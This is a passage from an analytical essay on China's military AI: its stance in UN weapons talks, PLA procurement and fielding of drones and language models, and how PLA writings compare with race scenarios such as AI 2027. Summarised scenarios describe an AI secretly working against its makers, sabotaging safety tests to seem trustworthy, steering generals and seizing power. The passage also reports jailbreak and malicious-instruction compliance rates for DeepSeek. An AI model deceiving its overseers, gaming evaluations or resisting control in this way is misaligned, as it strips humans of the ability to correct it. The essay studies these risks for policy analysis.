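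But there was already a market for blinding lasers, and nobody seems to be selling a weapon with all five of China's characteristics. The reply also depends on strict regulation of everything outside the ban. The working paper says countries should choose their own measures for this, so a government could comply by making secret rules.

### From the summits to Geneva

China has been less willing to sign documents outside the UN. It joined the call to action at the first summit on responsible military AI, in The Hague in 2023, but did not endorse the more detailed document from the Seoul summit the next year. Neither China nor the United States signed the declaration at the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026.

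China has said for years in Geneva that it would accept binding rules at some later point. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs told the UN in October 2025 that it supported negotiating a legally binding instrument "when the conditions are mature", by which China means that governments must first agree on what they are regulating. The next month China abstained on a UN resolution, supported by 156 countries, that called for urgent work on such an instrument. China's *Working paper* (2025), from the same month, repeated that the CCW was the best place for the talks and that rules must balance military needs against humanitarian concerns.

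The talks have since produced a broader description of these weapons than China's. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the UN's group of government experts, covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention, which would clearly include the loitering weapon in the example. The experts had provisionally reached consensus on this wording, so China did not block it, but the description defines only the subject of the talks, not what a treaty would ban. According to a UN transcript, the group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. That month, China's deputy UN ambassador, Sun Lei, urged governments to be cautious with military AI to avoid miscalculation and an arms race.

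On 29 October a UN committee voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, to call for negotiations. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) lists the five opponents as the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel.

The CCW's members then met in Geneva from 16 November. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the two countries weakened the treaty proposal. Russia rejected the word "negotiate", and by the end of the talks "elaborate" had replaced it and a reference to prohibitions was gone. Governments agreed to elaborate a possible accord by 2028 (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026), but they did not commit to binding rules.

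These accounts do not list China among the countries that weakened the text, and Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's reporting, includes it among those that supported a new protocol or were willing to have one. This is a more favorable position than its abstention a year earlier, but China gave up little by taking it. Russia's objections meant that China never had to say which weapons a protocol should ban, and a protocol that banned only weapons with all five of the characteristics China lists would leave the PLA free to build almost anything. Because the new talks also need consensus, China can still insist on that list. A proposal to ban any weapon that people cannot stop, whether or not it has the other four characteristics, would show how much China is willing to give up.

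## Does what the PLA buys and fields fit the warnings?

The PLA is buying military AI quickly and for almost every purpose, and its published procurement requests show little of the caution that its theorists recommend. But it seems to have put much less of this AI into service than it has asked for, and there is no public evidence that any of the new systems chooses and attacks targets without a person. This record could come from an army that ignores its own warnings, a cautious army, or one whose software doesn't work yet.

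A PLA request to companies for a drone swarm shows only what some officers want. If the swarm then flies on television, it has worked at least once, in conditions its makers chose. The PLA has fielded it only when ordinary units have it. Even then, those units may keep drones that can pick their own targets under a pilot's control for their whole service life.

### What the PLA asks companies for

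In the CSET study *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests for bids that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They used keywords and a language model to pick these out of a larger set, then read many by hand. The study covers command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence, surveillance and targeting, and mostly leaves robots and vehicles for later work.

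The number of requests is less alarming than it sounds, because virtual reality equipment, data labelling and smart manufacturing all count as AI-related. The researchers did not try to count the requests in each category. Most budgets were small and many deadlines were only three to six months away, so much of the money probably went on prototypes. They found no request for a major weapon, but they could not see secret purchases, so the most dangerous systems are the least likely to appear in the sample.

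Some of the requests are for decision-support systems at senior headquarters. The PLA wanted software that would display major events in China and abroad as they develop, predict unrest and political tension, and help commanders plan a response. The software would collect much of its information from news, social media and business data, partly through "deep web crawling".

Most of the targeting requests are for finding and tracking targets, and a few are for checking the damage after a strike. The PLA wanted programs that recognize submarines by sound, spot camouflaged soldiers and help missiles distinguish a target from the clutter around it. Most of these tools affect what an officer sees but do not decide whether to fire.

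One request that goes further is for a system that can control more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles (320 kilometres). Probasco and colleagues note that such a system could coordinate surveillance or missile attacks. If an officer spent 15 seconds on one picture from each of 80 aircraft, looking at them all would take 20 minutes, so the software would have to make most of the decisions.

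*China's AI Arsenal*, by the same three researchers, covers three years of requests and includes more of the hardware. The PLA has asked for large quantities of small, cheap drones, and for bodies and software for robot dogs and humanoid robots. It is also developing swarms that can identify and track an enemy and coordinate attacks.

The PLA has to award a contract before a system it requests can be fielded. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* analysed 338 suppliers of AI to the PLA and found that almost three-quarters reported no state ownership. These companies won 764 contracts, more than either of the other two groups of suppliers. The whole sample contained 2,857 award notices from 2023 and 2024, according to CSET's *Machines in the Alleyways*. Much of the PLA's AI thus comes from companies outside the traditional arms industry, but a contract doesn't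 show that what they delivered worked.

### Do the requests ask for safeguards?

Probasco and colleagues report no requests for software to explain its advice or for a person to approve attacks. One request specifies "high reliability" for the communications in a shared battlefield network, but not for an AI's judgement.

The PLA sets precise standards for some of the technology it seeks to buy. In one request for security cameras, it requires an "erroneous capture rate" below one in ten million. In another, it seeks a deepfake detector and three datasets for testing it. The study describes no similar requirements for software that locates the enemy for commanders.

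This is only weak evidence that the PLA doesn't care about safeguards. Probasco and colleagues were studying which abilities the PLA was seeking, and they quote short extracts from documents that are no longer online. A requirement for human approval could appear in a technical annex that only bidders see, or in the PLA's secret rules for operations. The PLA's immature testing standards would also make it hard to write a good requirement.

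Some of the requests do match the theorists' worries. PLA writers fear backdoors and deepfakes, and the PLA has asked for tools to detect both. They complain about a lack of data, and the PLA has asked for help recording ocean noise, salinity and the normal movements of ships. But these purchases would also help the PLA fight. The study describes no purchase that addresses the warnings about software that flatters a commander, or about a drone that carries on after losing its operator. Safeguards against these dangers might make a system slower or less useful in battle.

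The requests conflict with the warnings in one respect. PLA writers say that an enemy could poison the data an AI relies on, yet the PLA wants software that advises senior commanders using data from the open internet. In a crisis, an adversary could post thousands of false reports of troop movements, and the software might report an attack that nobody was preparing. *China's AI Arsenal* warns that attempts to deceive an enemy's AI in this way could lead to inadvertent escalation.

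### DeepSeek and other language models

The notices for language models show how fast the PLA can move. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) reports that an investigation by two US House committees found an October 2024 notice asking for the Chinese company Zhipu's GLM models on a military office network. DeepSeek released R1, the model that made it famous, in January 2025. By March, a unit in Anhui Province wanted DeepSeek for a cyber range, a closed network on which soldiers practise attack and defence.

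McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, quote that notice's request for "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". The House committees found the same two phrases in a notice dated 10 July, which may belong to the same project. In August 2025 another unit asked for a DeepSeek system to translate, write documents and analyse flight paths. McFaul and Bresnick also describe a request for a DeepSeek system to command a cluster of unmanned vehicles, which is much closer to what the theorists fear than a translation program is.

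In January 2026 the PLA sought servers for an "intelligent command information system" that would support development with DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen. In May, according to IANS, it wanted four families of Chinese models to help develop software and AI agents on an internal network without internet access. The PLA probably wants this isolation to protect its secrets. The isolation could also keep a misbehaving agent off the internet, but the agent would still be inside a military network, with whatever access its users had given it.

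These notices are a tiny part of what the PLA buys. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* reported in October 2025 that dozens of procurement documents for DeepSeek-based tools had appeared in the previous six months. The PLA's procurement site publishes about 25,000 notices a day. If "dozens" means 60, about one notice in 75,000 named DeepSeek. Reuters, in a story carried by BusinessWorld, counted a dozen such tenders and could not verify all of those Jamestown had seen. Neither count includes secret purchases or requests that don't name a model.

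It is harder to show that soldiers use the models. Recorded Future, an American threat-intelligence company, judged in its June 2025 study *Artificial Eyes* that the PLA was probably using DeepSeek for intelligence work. It relied on a Chinese contractor's claim to have supplied such a system, and warned that sellers have a reason to exaggerate. The same caution applies to Tianji, a military language model that the company DataExa launched in 2023. *An Analysis of China's First Military LLM*, by chinatechnosphere, lists combat planning and force allocation among Tianji's functions. The House committees identified no live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek. McFaul and Bresnick write that the PLA is "actively adopting" commercial models, but accept that procurement documents cannot support comprehensive claims about adoption.

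The PLA's own researchers have found faults in DeepSeek that matter for human control. Some experts quoted by the Jamestown Foundation reported that one DeepSeek model sometimes gave unstable or risky tactical advice, including overly aggressive target assignments. Others warned that decisions nobody can explain would weaken human oversight. Even institutions that support DeepSeek want the PLA to verify its benefits and preserve human authority.

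These researchers treat the faults mainly as a reason to build better models. In June 2024 a team from the Academy of Military Sciences and civilian universities wrote that current language models hallucinated too much for direct use in intelligence work. According to Recorded Future, the same team had trained a specialized model based on Llama, from the American company Meta, and claimed it could help with intelligence analysis and command decisions.

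Fear of foreign technology has not stopped such work either. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, drew on more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found that military researchers had trained Chinese systems on the outputs of models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A system trained this way can pick up the American model's errors, even if it runs entirely on Chinese computers.

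### What the PLA has shown and what its units have

On 3 September 2025 the PLA held a parade in Beijing that included unmanned ground vehicles, underwater drones and jets designed to fly alongside piloted aircraft. Official media praised the forces' "high degree of intelligentization". But Wang and colleagues point out that People's Daily used the term for three things: unmanned weapons, simulations for rehearsing the parade, and AI for keeping track of the equipment. The parade could show that the hardware exists, but not how well its software chooses targets.

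On 30 July 2026, Xi called for wider use of unmanned technologies and for "rigorous combat-oriented test and evaluation", and said that combat capability was the criterion for judging modernization, according to Xinhua's *Xi Focus* (2026). Such testing could catch a drone that attacks the wrong truck, but it might pass one that attacks the right truck without human approval. In Xinhua's account, Xi says nothing about keeping people in control of these systems.

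Drone swarms have shown the most public progress. In January 2026 state television showed researchers at the National University of Defense Technology testing swarm software on real drones, and reported that one operator could control more than 200 drones while they divided up tasks such as watching several targets. On 25 March state television broadcast the first full demonstration of Atlas, a swarm system with a launch vehicle, a command vehicle and a support vehicle. *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors* (Liang, 2026) quotes an institute of the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group as saying that China is moving from small demonstrations to systematic deployment. The institute also cautioned that looking impressive is not the same as being effective in combat.

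The number of drones is weak evidence of their autonomy. In light shows, one computer can fly thousands of drones along preprogrammed routes. But if the 200 drones do choose their own tasks, their operator is at best on the loop, supervising the drones without approving each choice.

Hongshan, a newer system, may go beyond swarms of a single type of drone. *Upgraded China-made autonomous mission management system to debut at Airshow China 2026* (Liang, 2026) describes it as software that connects drones in the air, on land and at sea and uses AI to complete several tasks. Its state-owned maker said it would debut at the Zhuhai airshow of 7–13 December. Companies also use airshows to find customers, so its appearance there doesn't show that the PLA has bought it.

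Units already have simpler machines. *Unmanned Equipment Deployed in Combat Training* (China Military Online, August 2026) shows soldiers training with robot dogs and drones, and *When Drones Swoop* (China Military Online, 2026) shows army drones scouting and striking an unmanned boat. *PLA Air Force unveils three-drone system with GJ-3A debut* (Liang, 2026) reports that the air force uses three types of large drone to supply intelligence to the other services. None of these reports explains who or what chooses the targets.

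| System | Requested | Demonstrated | Fielded | Used with real autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision support for commanders | Yes | Not in public | Unknown | No evidence |
| Language models for documents and intelligence | Yes, with some contracts awarded | In research and pilots | Probably, in some units | No evidence |
| Language model commanding unmanned vehicles | Yes | Not in public | No evidence | No evidence |
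| Drone swarms | Yes | Yes, in 2026 | Unclear | No evidence |
| Unmanned jets that fly with piloted ones | Mostly outside the CSET study | Yes, in the 2025 parade | Unclear | No evidence |
| Robot dogs | Yes | Yes | At least in training | No evidence |
| Large reconnaissance drones | Mostly outside the CSET study | Yes | Yes | No evidence |

The last column applies only to these newer systems. In the 1990s China bought the Harpy, an Israeli loitering weapon that attacks enemy radars without an operator's approval. The PLA therefore accepted a narrow form of autonomy long before it wrote about intelligentized warfare. The Harpy searches for radar signals, which are much easier to recognize than a missile launcher among trucks.

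Wang and colleagues reviewed PLA publications up to July 2025 and found many reports of units using AI in warehouses, education and training. But they found only conceptual discussion of AI that speeds up decisions or coordinates many machines, with no concrete applications or published results. The swarm tests and the Atlas demonstration have since shown coordination in practice. The newer evidence on faster decisions is still mainly requests, such as the one for a command information system in January 2026.

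### Why so little has reached the units

How quickly the PLA buys AI is the best evidence that the warnings do not bind anyone. About two months after DeepSeek released R1, a unit asked for DeepSeek's AI in a system for practising cyberattacks. In February 2024, researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences had warned that the limits of ChatGPT-like tools in command systems could have catastrophic consequences. Two years later, the PLA was seeking servers to develop such a system. But models had improved a great deal by then, so a buyer could have taken the warning seriously and decided that it was out of date.

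Buying quickly can also be a careful way to learn. In November 2023, researchers at the same academy advised introducing generative AI into technical intelligence work gradually and evaluating the results. A cheap six-month trial would follow this advice if the PLA dropped the systems that failed. The requests don't show whether it dropped them.

Slow fielding might instead mean that the PLA is reluctant to delegate. DroneXL's *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First* (2026) reports that PLA Daily writers complain that drone warfare is too fast for China's chain of command. They point to Delta, software that Ukrainian forces use to share battlefield information. If Chinese officers must still ask their superiors before acting, machines have presumably not taken over those decisions.

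But this reluctance may have nothing to do with the dangers of AI. The American analysts in DroneXL's report doubt that the party will let its officers decide, which is a question of political control. If Xi distrusts his officers, as Lim argues, he might let software make decisions that he would not leave to them, and the PLA could then be quick to delegate to machines.

The simplest explanation is that much of the technology isn't ready, which would hold the PLA back even if nobody there had written a warning. Russia and Ukraine have had strong reasons to use autonomous swarms, yet Wang and colleagues noted in March 2026 that soldiers in that war still flew most drones by hand, without coordination between the drones. They also judged that AI was good at finding and classifying targets but still too brittle for complex tactical decisions. The PLA's record roughly matches that judgment.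 It has fielded reconnaissance drones and warehouse software and demonstrated swarms, but it is still seeking much of its command software.

A cautious army might show the same pattern, since the least reliable uses of AI are often also the most dangerous. It will be easier to tell caution from immature technology once the software works. Suppose a swarm passes realistic trials, including some under jamming. If the PLA then fields it but requires an officer to approve each attack, and accepts missing some targets as a result, the warnings, or something like them, are having an effect. If the PLA allows full autonomy as soon as the swarm passes, only the technology was holding it back.

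Outsiders could see some of this in staffing and exercises. A brigade that keeps one operator for every four drones, when the software could manage 200, is using extra staff to keep humans in control. If observers detect jamming during an exercise and the drones turn back or circle, their designers have probably limited what they may do alone. If the drones go on to attack moving targets, they are selecting those targets without a person. The full text of a contract would be better evidence if it specified what the software must do when it loses contact with its operator, and whether the PLA can reject a system that hits its targets but does not stop when ordered.

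## Do the writings contradict scenarios in which China's military ignores the risk of losing control?

PLA writings contradict the idea that China's military has never noticed that AI can get out of control. But the best-known race scenarios don't depend on that idea. They mostly describe leaders, American as much as Chinese, who press on despite the risk because they are afraid of falling behind. PLA writings do little to contradict these scenarios, and the writers' calls for speed support them.

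In the scenarios, "loss of control" usually means that people can no longer supervise or shut down an AI because it has become much more intelligent than they are. Most PLA writers use the term more broadly.

### What happens in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month scenario of how superhuman AI might arrive. It draws on trends, expert comments and about 25 tabletop exercises, and is meant as a prediction, not a recommendation. In the scenario, two fictional companies compete, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China.

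China is the weaker side throughout. In mid-2026 it has about 12 per cent of the world's computing power for AI and is roughly six months behind. In early 2027 its spies steal one of OpenBrain's models. That August it approaches American diplomats about an arms control treaty because it fears losing the race, but the White House prefers to widen its lead and asks the Pentagon to plan attacks on Chinese data centres. The American president wonders whether it is safe to connect AI to military command networks, but OpenBrain promises that its systems are fully obedient.

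OpenBrain's researchers then find signs that their newest model is secretly working against them. A committee of company and government officials votes on whether to keep using it, and the story has an ending for each result.

If the committee votes to keep racing, DeepCent is soon three months behind. Chinese safety researchers convince the general secretary that AI may not share its makers' goals, and *AI 2027* describes him as "genuinely scared". He also fears that the Americans could use AI to overthrow his government, and he offers "unprecedented concessions" in return for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders argue to the president that they shouldn't stop while they are winning, and he agrees. In 2028 the American AI persuades the US military that China is building terrifying weapons, so the generals put aside their "discomfort at taking humans out of the loop". *AI 2027* covers the Chinese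 side of this decision in one sentence, which says that China's AIs make the same argument in Beijing. By 2030 the two countries' AIs have together designed a new AI, which has wiped out humanity.

If the committee votes to slow down, OpenBrain shuts off the suspect model and builds safer ones. DeepCent suspects that its model has the same fault, but it has "no way to slow down without falling further behind". *AI 2027* says the party "succumbs to wishful thinking" and orders a quick remedy that won't reduce performance. The remedy fails, and no one in Beijing notices. China's leaders do not fully trust the AI at first, but by June 2028 it is working in their military and advising their government, and it has produced a great deal of evidence that it is trustworthy. American diplomats offer a set of tests. The Chinese have older models build and run them, and the AI passes, possibly because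 it has sabotaged the tests. The United States builds a robot army in this ending too.

China looks worse in the slowdown ending than in the other one, but even there its leaders test their AI. The test misleads them, and under pressure they mistakenly believe a convenient answer, as armies have often done with human advisers.

*AI 2027* is weak evidence about the PLA in particular. It describes the American decision to deploy in much more detail, and its summary gives the race with China as one reason the US government puts AI "aggressively throughout the military". It also acknowledges that its later chapters are guesses about machines more capable than its writers.

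### What other authors expect of China

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, described a similar race in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he wrote that China might steal American methods and then reach superintelligence sooner "if they're willing to apply less caution". Some of the caution he had in mind was "unreasonable regulation and delay". He did not predict that China would do this, and said he did not know the party's intentions. But if the United States led by only two months, he expected it to "almost certainly race, no holds barred", without being able to slow down for safety.

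*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes pressures that would act on any government. An army without AI would lose to one that has it, so armies hand authority to AI through many small decisions that each seem sensible. Officials who fear defeat might also accept a 10 per cent or greater chance of losing control. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept at most a three-in-a-million chance that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere.

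They think China might sabotage a US crash programme to build superintelligence if one began, partly from fear that the United States would lose control. They advise armed forces to adopt AI weapons and to integrate AI into command "carefully".

*2028* (2026), a paper by the American AI company Anthropic, names the PLA and describes two possible futures, one in which democracies have a large lead and one in which China has caught up. Anthropic expects a close race to push companies on both sides to release models before testing them properly, and to make both governments reluctant to regulate. It also writes that a government could field a new targeting or swarm capability "in weeks, not years", and that the PLA already uses DeepSeek's models to coordinate unmanned vehicles. The public evidence for the DeepSeek claim is a procurement request, and most of the PLA's record so far points to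 slower fielding. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and wants the US government to restrict their supply of chips further, so it has an interest in making the threat look immediate.

Kokotajlo's team has since written a more hopeful scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*. As Rodriguez and Cox describe it, the United States and China agree to ban runaway self-improvement and check each other's compliance. Superintelligence then arrives in 2040, after ten years of work on making it safe. This scenario would make little sense if the team thought Beijing didn't care about the danger.

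### Ignorance, indifference or fear

The claim that the PLA "ignores" the risk can mean three things. Suppose that engineers test software for commanding drones, and in one trial out of 50 it fails to stop when ordered. One general never hears about the failure. Another hears about it but doesn't think it matters. A third is alarmed, but believes that the Americans will field similar software within a month and approves the software anyway. All three would deploy it, so an observer could not tell from the deployment alone which general was in charge.

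| Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| The PLA does not see the risk | Its officers describe the same danger |
| It sees the risk but does not care | It gives up speed, money or a useful weapon in order to keep control |
| It sees the risk but deploys because it fears falling behind | It holds back a system that the United States already has |

The easiest claim to test is that China's military is unaware of the risks. That is false for dangers like runaway drones, poisoned data and commanders who trust flattering software, all of which PLA writers have described. Wang and colleagues also conclude that many PLA decision-makers are starting to recognize that adding AI may create weaknesses for an enemy to exploit.

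The idea that China's military ignores the risk of losing control is closer to the truth when the risk is an AI that outwits its operators. Rong and Hu raised that danger in 2025, but few PLA writers have followed them. The officers in this literature are less worried about it than the Chinese leader in *AI 2027* is. But he learns about it from civilian researchers, and Xi could also come to understand it without hearing about it from a general. China's internet regulator has published a scenario of AI escaping human control, and its security ministry has warned the public about AI that evades its rules.

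Indifference to the risk is harder to rule out, because the PLA can publish a warning in a newspaper without giving anything up. It would be better evidence of concern if the PLA had given up something of military value to reduce the risk. There is no public record of it doing so, though it would probably keep such a decision secret.

China's leaders also have a self-interested reason to worry about losing control of AI. An army at war might tolerate a drone that mistakes a bus in Taiwan for a missile launcher, because the people killed are on the other side. But software that stops obeying orders threatens the PLA's own troops and the party's command over them. The leaders are therefore unlikely to be completely indifferent to the danger the scenarios describe, provided they believe it is real.

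Fear of falling behind is the motive that best fits the writings. Rong and Hu advised guarding against an enemy's surprise attack with AGI, and in November 2026 Zhang Xicheng called failure to respond to intelligentization the greatest risk. An officer who believes this can agree with every warning about AI and still want the military to adopt it quickly.

China's nuclear history counts against this explanation. During the Cold War the United States and the Soviet Union each built tens of thousands of warheads, while China kept at most a few hundred and accepted being far behind for decades. Its leaders reasoned that a few surviving missiles would be enough to deter an attack. Whether they would accept being behind in AI depends on whether an inferior AI can also deter a superior one. If American AI could find and disable China's missiles, as some Chinese experts fear, a small but safe AI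 force would not be enough. China's recent nuclear build-up also suggests that its leaders are less willing to stay behind than they used to be.

### Would the party trust a machine with its army?

The PLA's insistence on human command does not necessarily contradict the scenarios, because people in *AI 2027* mostly stay formally in charge. In the race ending, the American AI still needs permission for major decisions, and officials almost always grant it because the AI's advice is so good. A PLA commander could do the same, and so lose control in practice, without breaking the rule that people make the final decision.

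The rule would help most against sudden changes, such as a proposal to let software launch an invasion. It would help much less against the gradual transfer that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, because no single step would take the decision away from the commander.

The Chinese Communist Party's intolerance of rivals is a better argument against the scenarios. The party has forced powerful companies to submit and has purged the PLA. Since it distrusts its own generals, it has good reason to distrust a machine that is smarter than they are. Aschenbrenner considered this and wrote that the party might decide AI threatened it and stifle the technology with regulation, but he would not count on it.

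But the same fear could make AI more attractive to the party. Human generals can organize coups, and soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on crowds. Aschenbrenner also imagined a robot army that obeyed one leader perfectly, which would remove the risk of a coup. A party worried about disloyal officers might want such an army more than any other government would.

The effect of the party's fear depends on whether it can tell an obedient machine from one that only seems obedient. It has plenty of experience testing what models say. Developers have to register public AI products and pass a security assessment, and the rules forbid output that undermines state power. But a model could learn to give the approved answer about Taiwan every time and still resist being switched off. In *AI 2027*, China's leaders are rightly suspicious of their AI at first, but lose that suspicion because the AI keeps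 passing tests. It then helps overthrow the party around 2030.

The party's suspicion should therefore make it slower to give AI authority over troops. The delay would be valuable if it left time to develop better tests, but it would not protect a party that relied on the wrong ones.

### Would caution survive a crisis?

Most PLA warnings are about weapons that fail, which an army can repair or ground. The scenarios are about a system that performs very well and hides what it is doing, so an army that was very careful about drones could still lose control of such a system. Its experience might even mislead it, because a steady fall in errors over the years would look like proof that the machines had become safe.

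Still, an organization that records failures, investigates them and listens to bad news is better prepared for any kind of AI, including kinds it has not imagined. The PLA's warnings would be stronger evidence against these scenarios if the PLA had such habits, but its problem with falsified reports suggests that it often lacks them.

Countries can also abandon rules once a war begins. The United States signed a treaty in 1930 that forbade submarines to sink merchant ships without first getting their crews to safety. Within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, the US Navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan. But Germany and Britain did not use poison gas against each other on the battlefield in the same war, largely because each expected the other to reply in kind. If these cases are a guide, wartime caution lasts when breaking a rule would quickly hurt the army that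 broke it. An army would then learn to be cautious with AI if its systems failed at once, but not if they won battles for a year before they betrayed anyone.

A leader could understand the risk of losing control and still accept it. Suppose Xi's advisers put the chance of losing control of a new military AI at 10 per cent. They also see a 40 per cent chance of defeat by the United States without the AI, and think deploying it would remove the risk of defeat. Holding back then makes sense only if losing control would be more than four times as bad as defeat. It surely would be for humanity as a whole, but leaders who expect defeat to end the party's rule, and perhaps their own lives, may consider the two about equally bad.

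Restraint is even less appealing to China if its rival deploys such systems. If both countries deploy them, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of losing control, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9² = 19 per cent. If China alone holds back, the chance falls only to 10 per cent. China would be behind its rival, and more than half of the danger would remain. An agreement that stopped both countries from deploying the systems would remove all of the danger.

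The numbers are invented, but they show which warnings could change a leader's mind. An article saying that AI might get out of control would not sway advisers who already assume a 10 per cent risk, but evidence that the risk was 50 per cent would, as would evidence that the Americans were holding back too. PLA writers offer neither kind of evidence, since they seldom estimate how likely a loss of control is and generally assume that the United States is pushing ahead.

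### Does China's political system make its AI more dangerous?

Some American analysts think the scenarios are too even-handed. Remler (2026), in *Red Lines*, a study for the think tank CNAS, argues that the greatest risks from Chinese AI are "products of the political system" that builds and uses it. The party sees AI as a tool for surveillance, influence and war, and no Chinese company has the legal right or political room to refuse when the party asks for help. Remler also complains that Western researchers have focused on the dangers of American models and given Chinese developers "a free pass".

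Remler accepts that the party tolerates no independent centre of power. Yet the party is eager to spread advanced AI at home and abroad, which Remler takes as a sign that its system of control is strong. This eagerness could also reflect overconfidence. After decades of controlling newspapers, companies and generals, the party may assume that its methods will work on AI as well.

Most of the dangers in Remler's study come from AI that does what the party wants. An efficient censorship system, for example, is dangerous to the people it censors because the party controls it. These dangers are serious reasons to object to Chinese power, but they are not evidence that the PLA would lose control of its AI.

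The figures on Chinese models are more relevant. According to Anthropic, only three of the 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results by 2025. An American government centre found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models. Remler reports that AI agents built on DeepSeek were 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions. These tests measure how easily outsiders can misuse a model, not whether it has goals of its own. But if the PLA used such agents, an enemy might be able to give them orders, and laboratories that test poorly for misuse are less likely to test carefully for hidden goals.

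The political system matters most when an insider notices a problem. In *AI 2027*, a whistleblower gives the safety team's memo to the New York Times. Congress demands documents, the public is furious, and the government sets up the committee that votes on the suspect model. A Chinese engineer with the same memo would have no newspaper willing to print it. PLA Daily apparently can't even say that officers frightened by the purges might be corrupting the army's data.

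However, American institutions do not guarantee a better result. The committee votes six to four in both endings, once to continue and once to slow down, so the fate of humanity depends on two people changing their minds. Autocracy also has one advantage, since a frightened leader could halt every Chinese laboratory within days, without a vote or a lawsuit. Although China's system would make a bad decision harder to correct, it would not make the leader more likely to want one.

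### How the US military compares

American military policy shows the same mixture of caution and hurry. On 9 January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed an AI Acceleration Strategy. In it he told the department to accept that moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", and asked for the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. The PLA unit that wanted DeepSeek's AI in 2025 took about two months to ask for it. If a PLA document contained Hegseth's sentence about alignment, foreign analysts would quote it as proof that China sees the danger and deploys AI anyway.

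American commentators also make the PLA's argument for speed. In The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*, the former defence and intelligence official Aaron Estes says that once models are good enough, the advantage goes to whoever deploys them fastest and is most willing to use them.

Both sides may also be exaggerating how freely the other can act. The Cipher Brief's article claims that China can put its technology companies to work for its military "tomorrow", while the United States "has to pass a bill first". But Hegseth needed no new law to sign the strategy. Even Remler notes that practical friction slows the PLA's use of civilian technology, and PLA writers themselves complain that their chain of command is too slow for drone warfare. Americans and Chinese officers who overestimate the other side's speed will conclude that there is no time for caution.

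The US record is better in one way, because outsiders can hold the Pentagon to its public directive on autonomous weapons but have no such rule for the PLA. In diplomacy, China's record is sometimes better. At the Geneva talks in November, for example, the United States helped weaken the treaty proposal.

The comparison with the Pentagon shows that calls for speed, broad promises of human control and a lack of visible sacrifices are normal for a large military that thinks it is in a race. This doesn't show that the PLA is safe, but anyone who infers recklessness from its record would have to infer it from the Pentagon's too, and with better evidence, because the Pentagon publishes more.

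If fear of the other side is the main cause, changing what each side expects of the other should do more than further warnings. In a report that Axios' *First look* (2026) covered in July, Larsen and other researchers recommended a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China. In September the Center for American Progress, an American think tank, urged both governments to use their talks that month to share their worries about losing control of AI, since recent incidents with rogue AI might have made them more willing to listen. In *AI 2027* the Chinese leader asks for a pause and the American president refuses. The PLA's writings cannot show whether Xi would ask for a pause, or whether his generals would comply with one.
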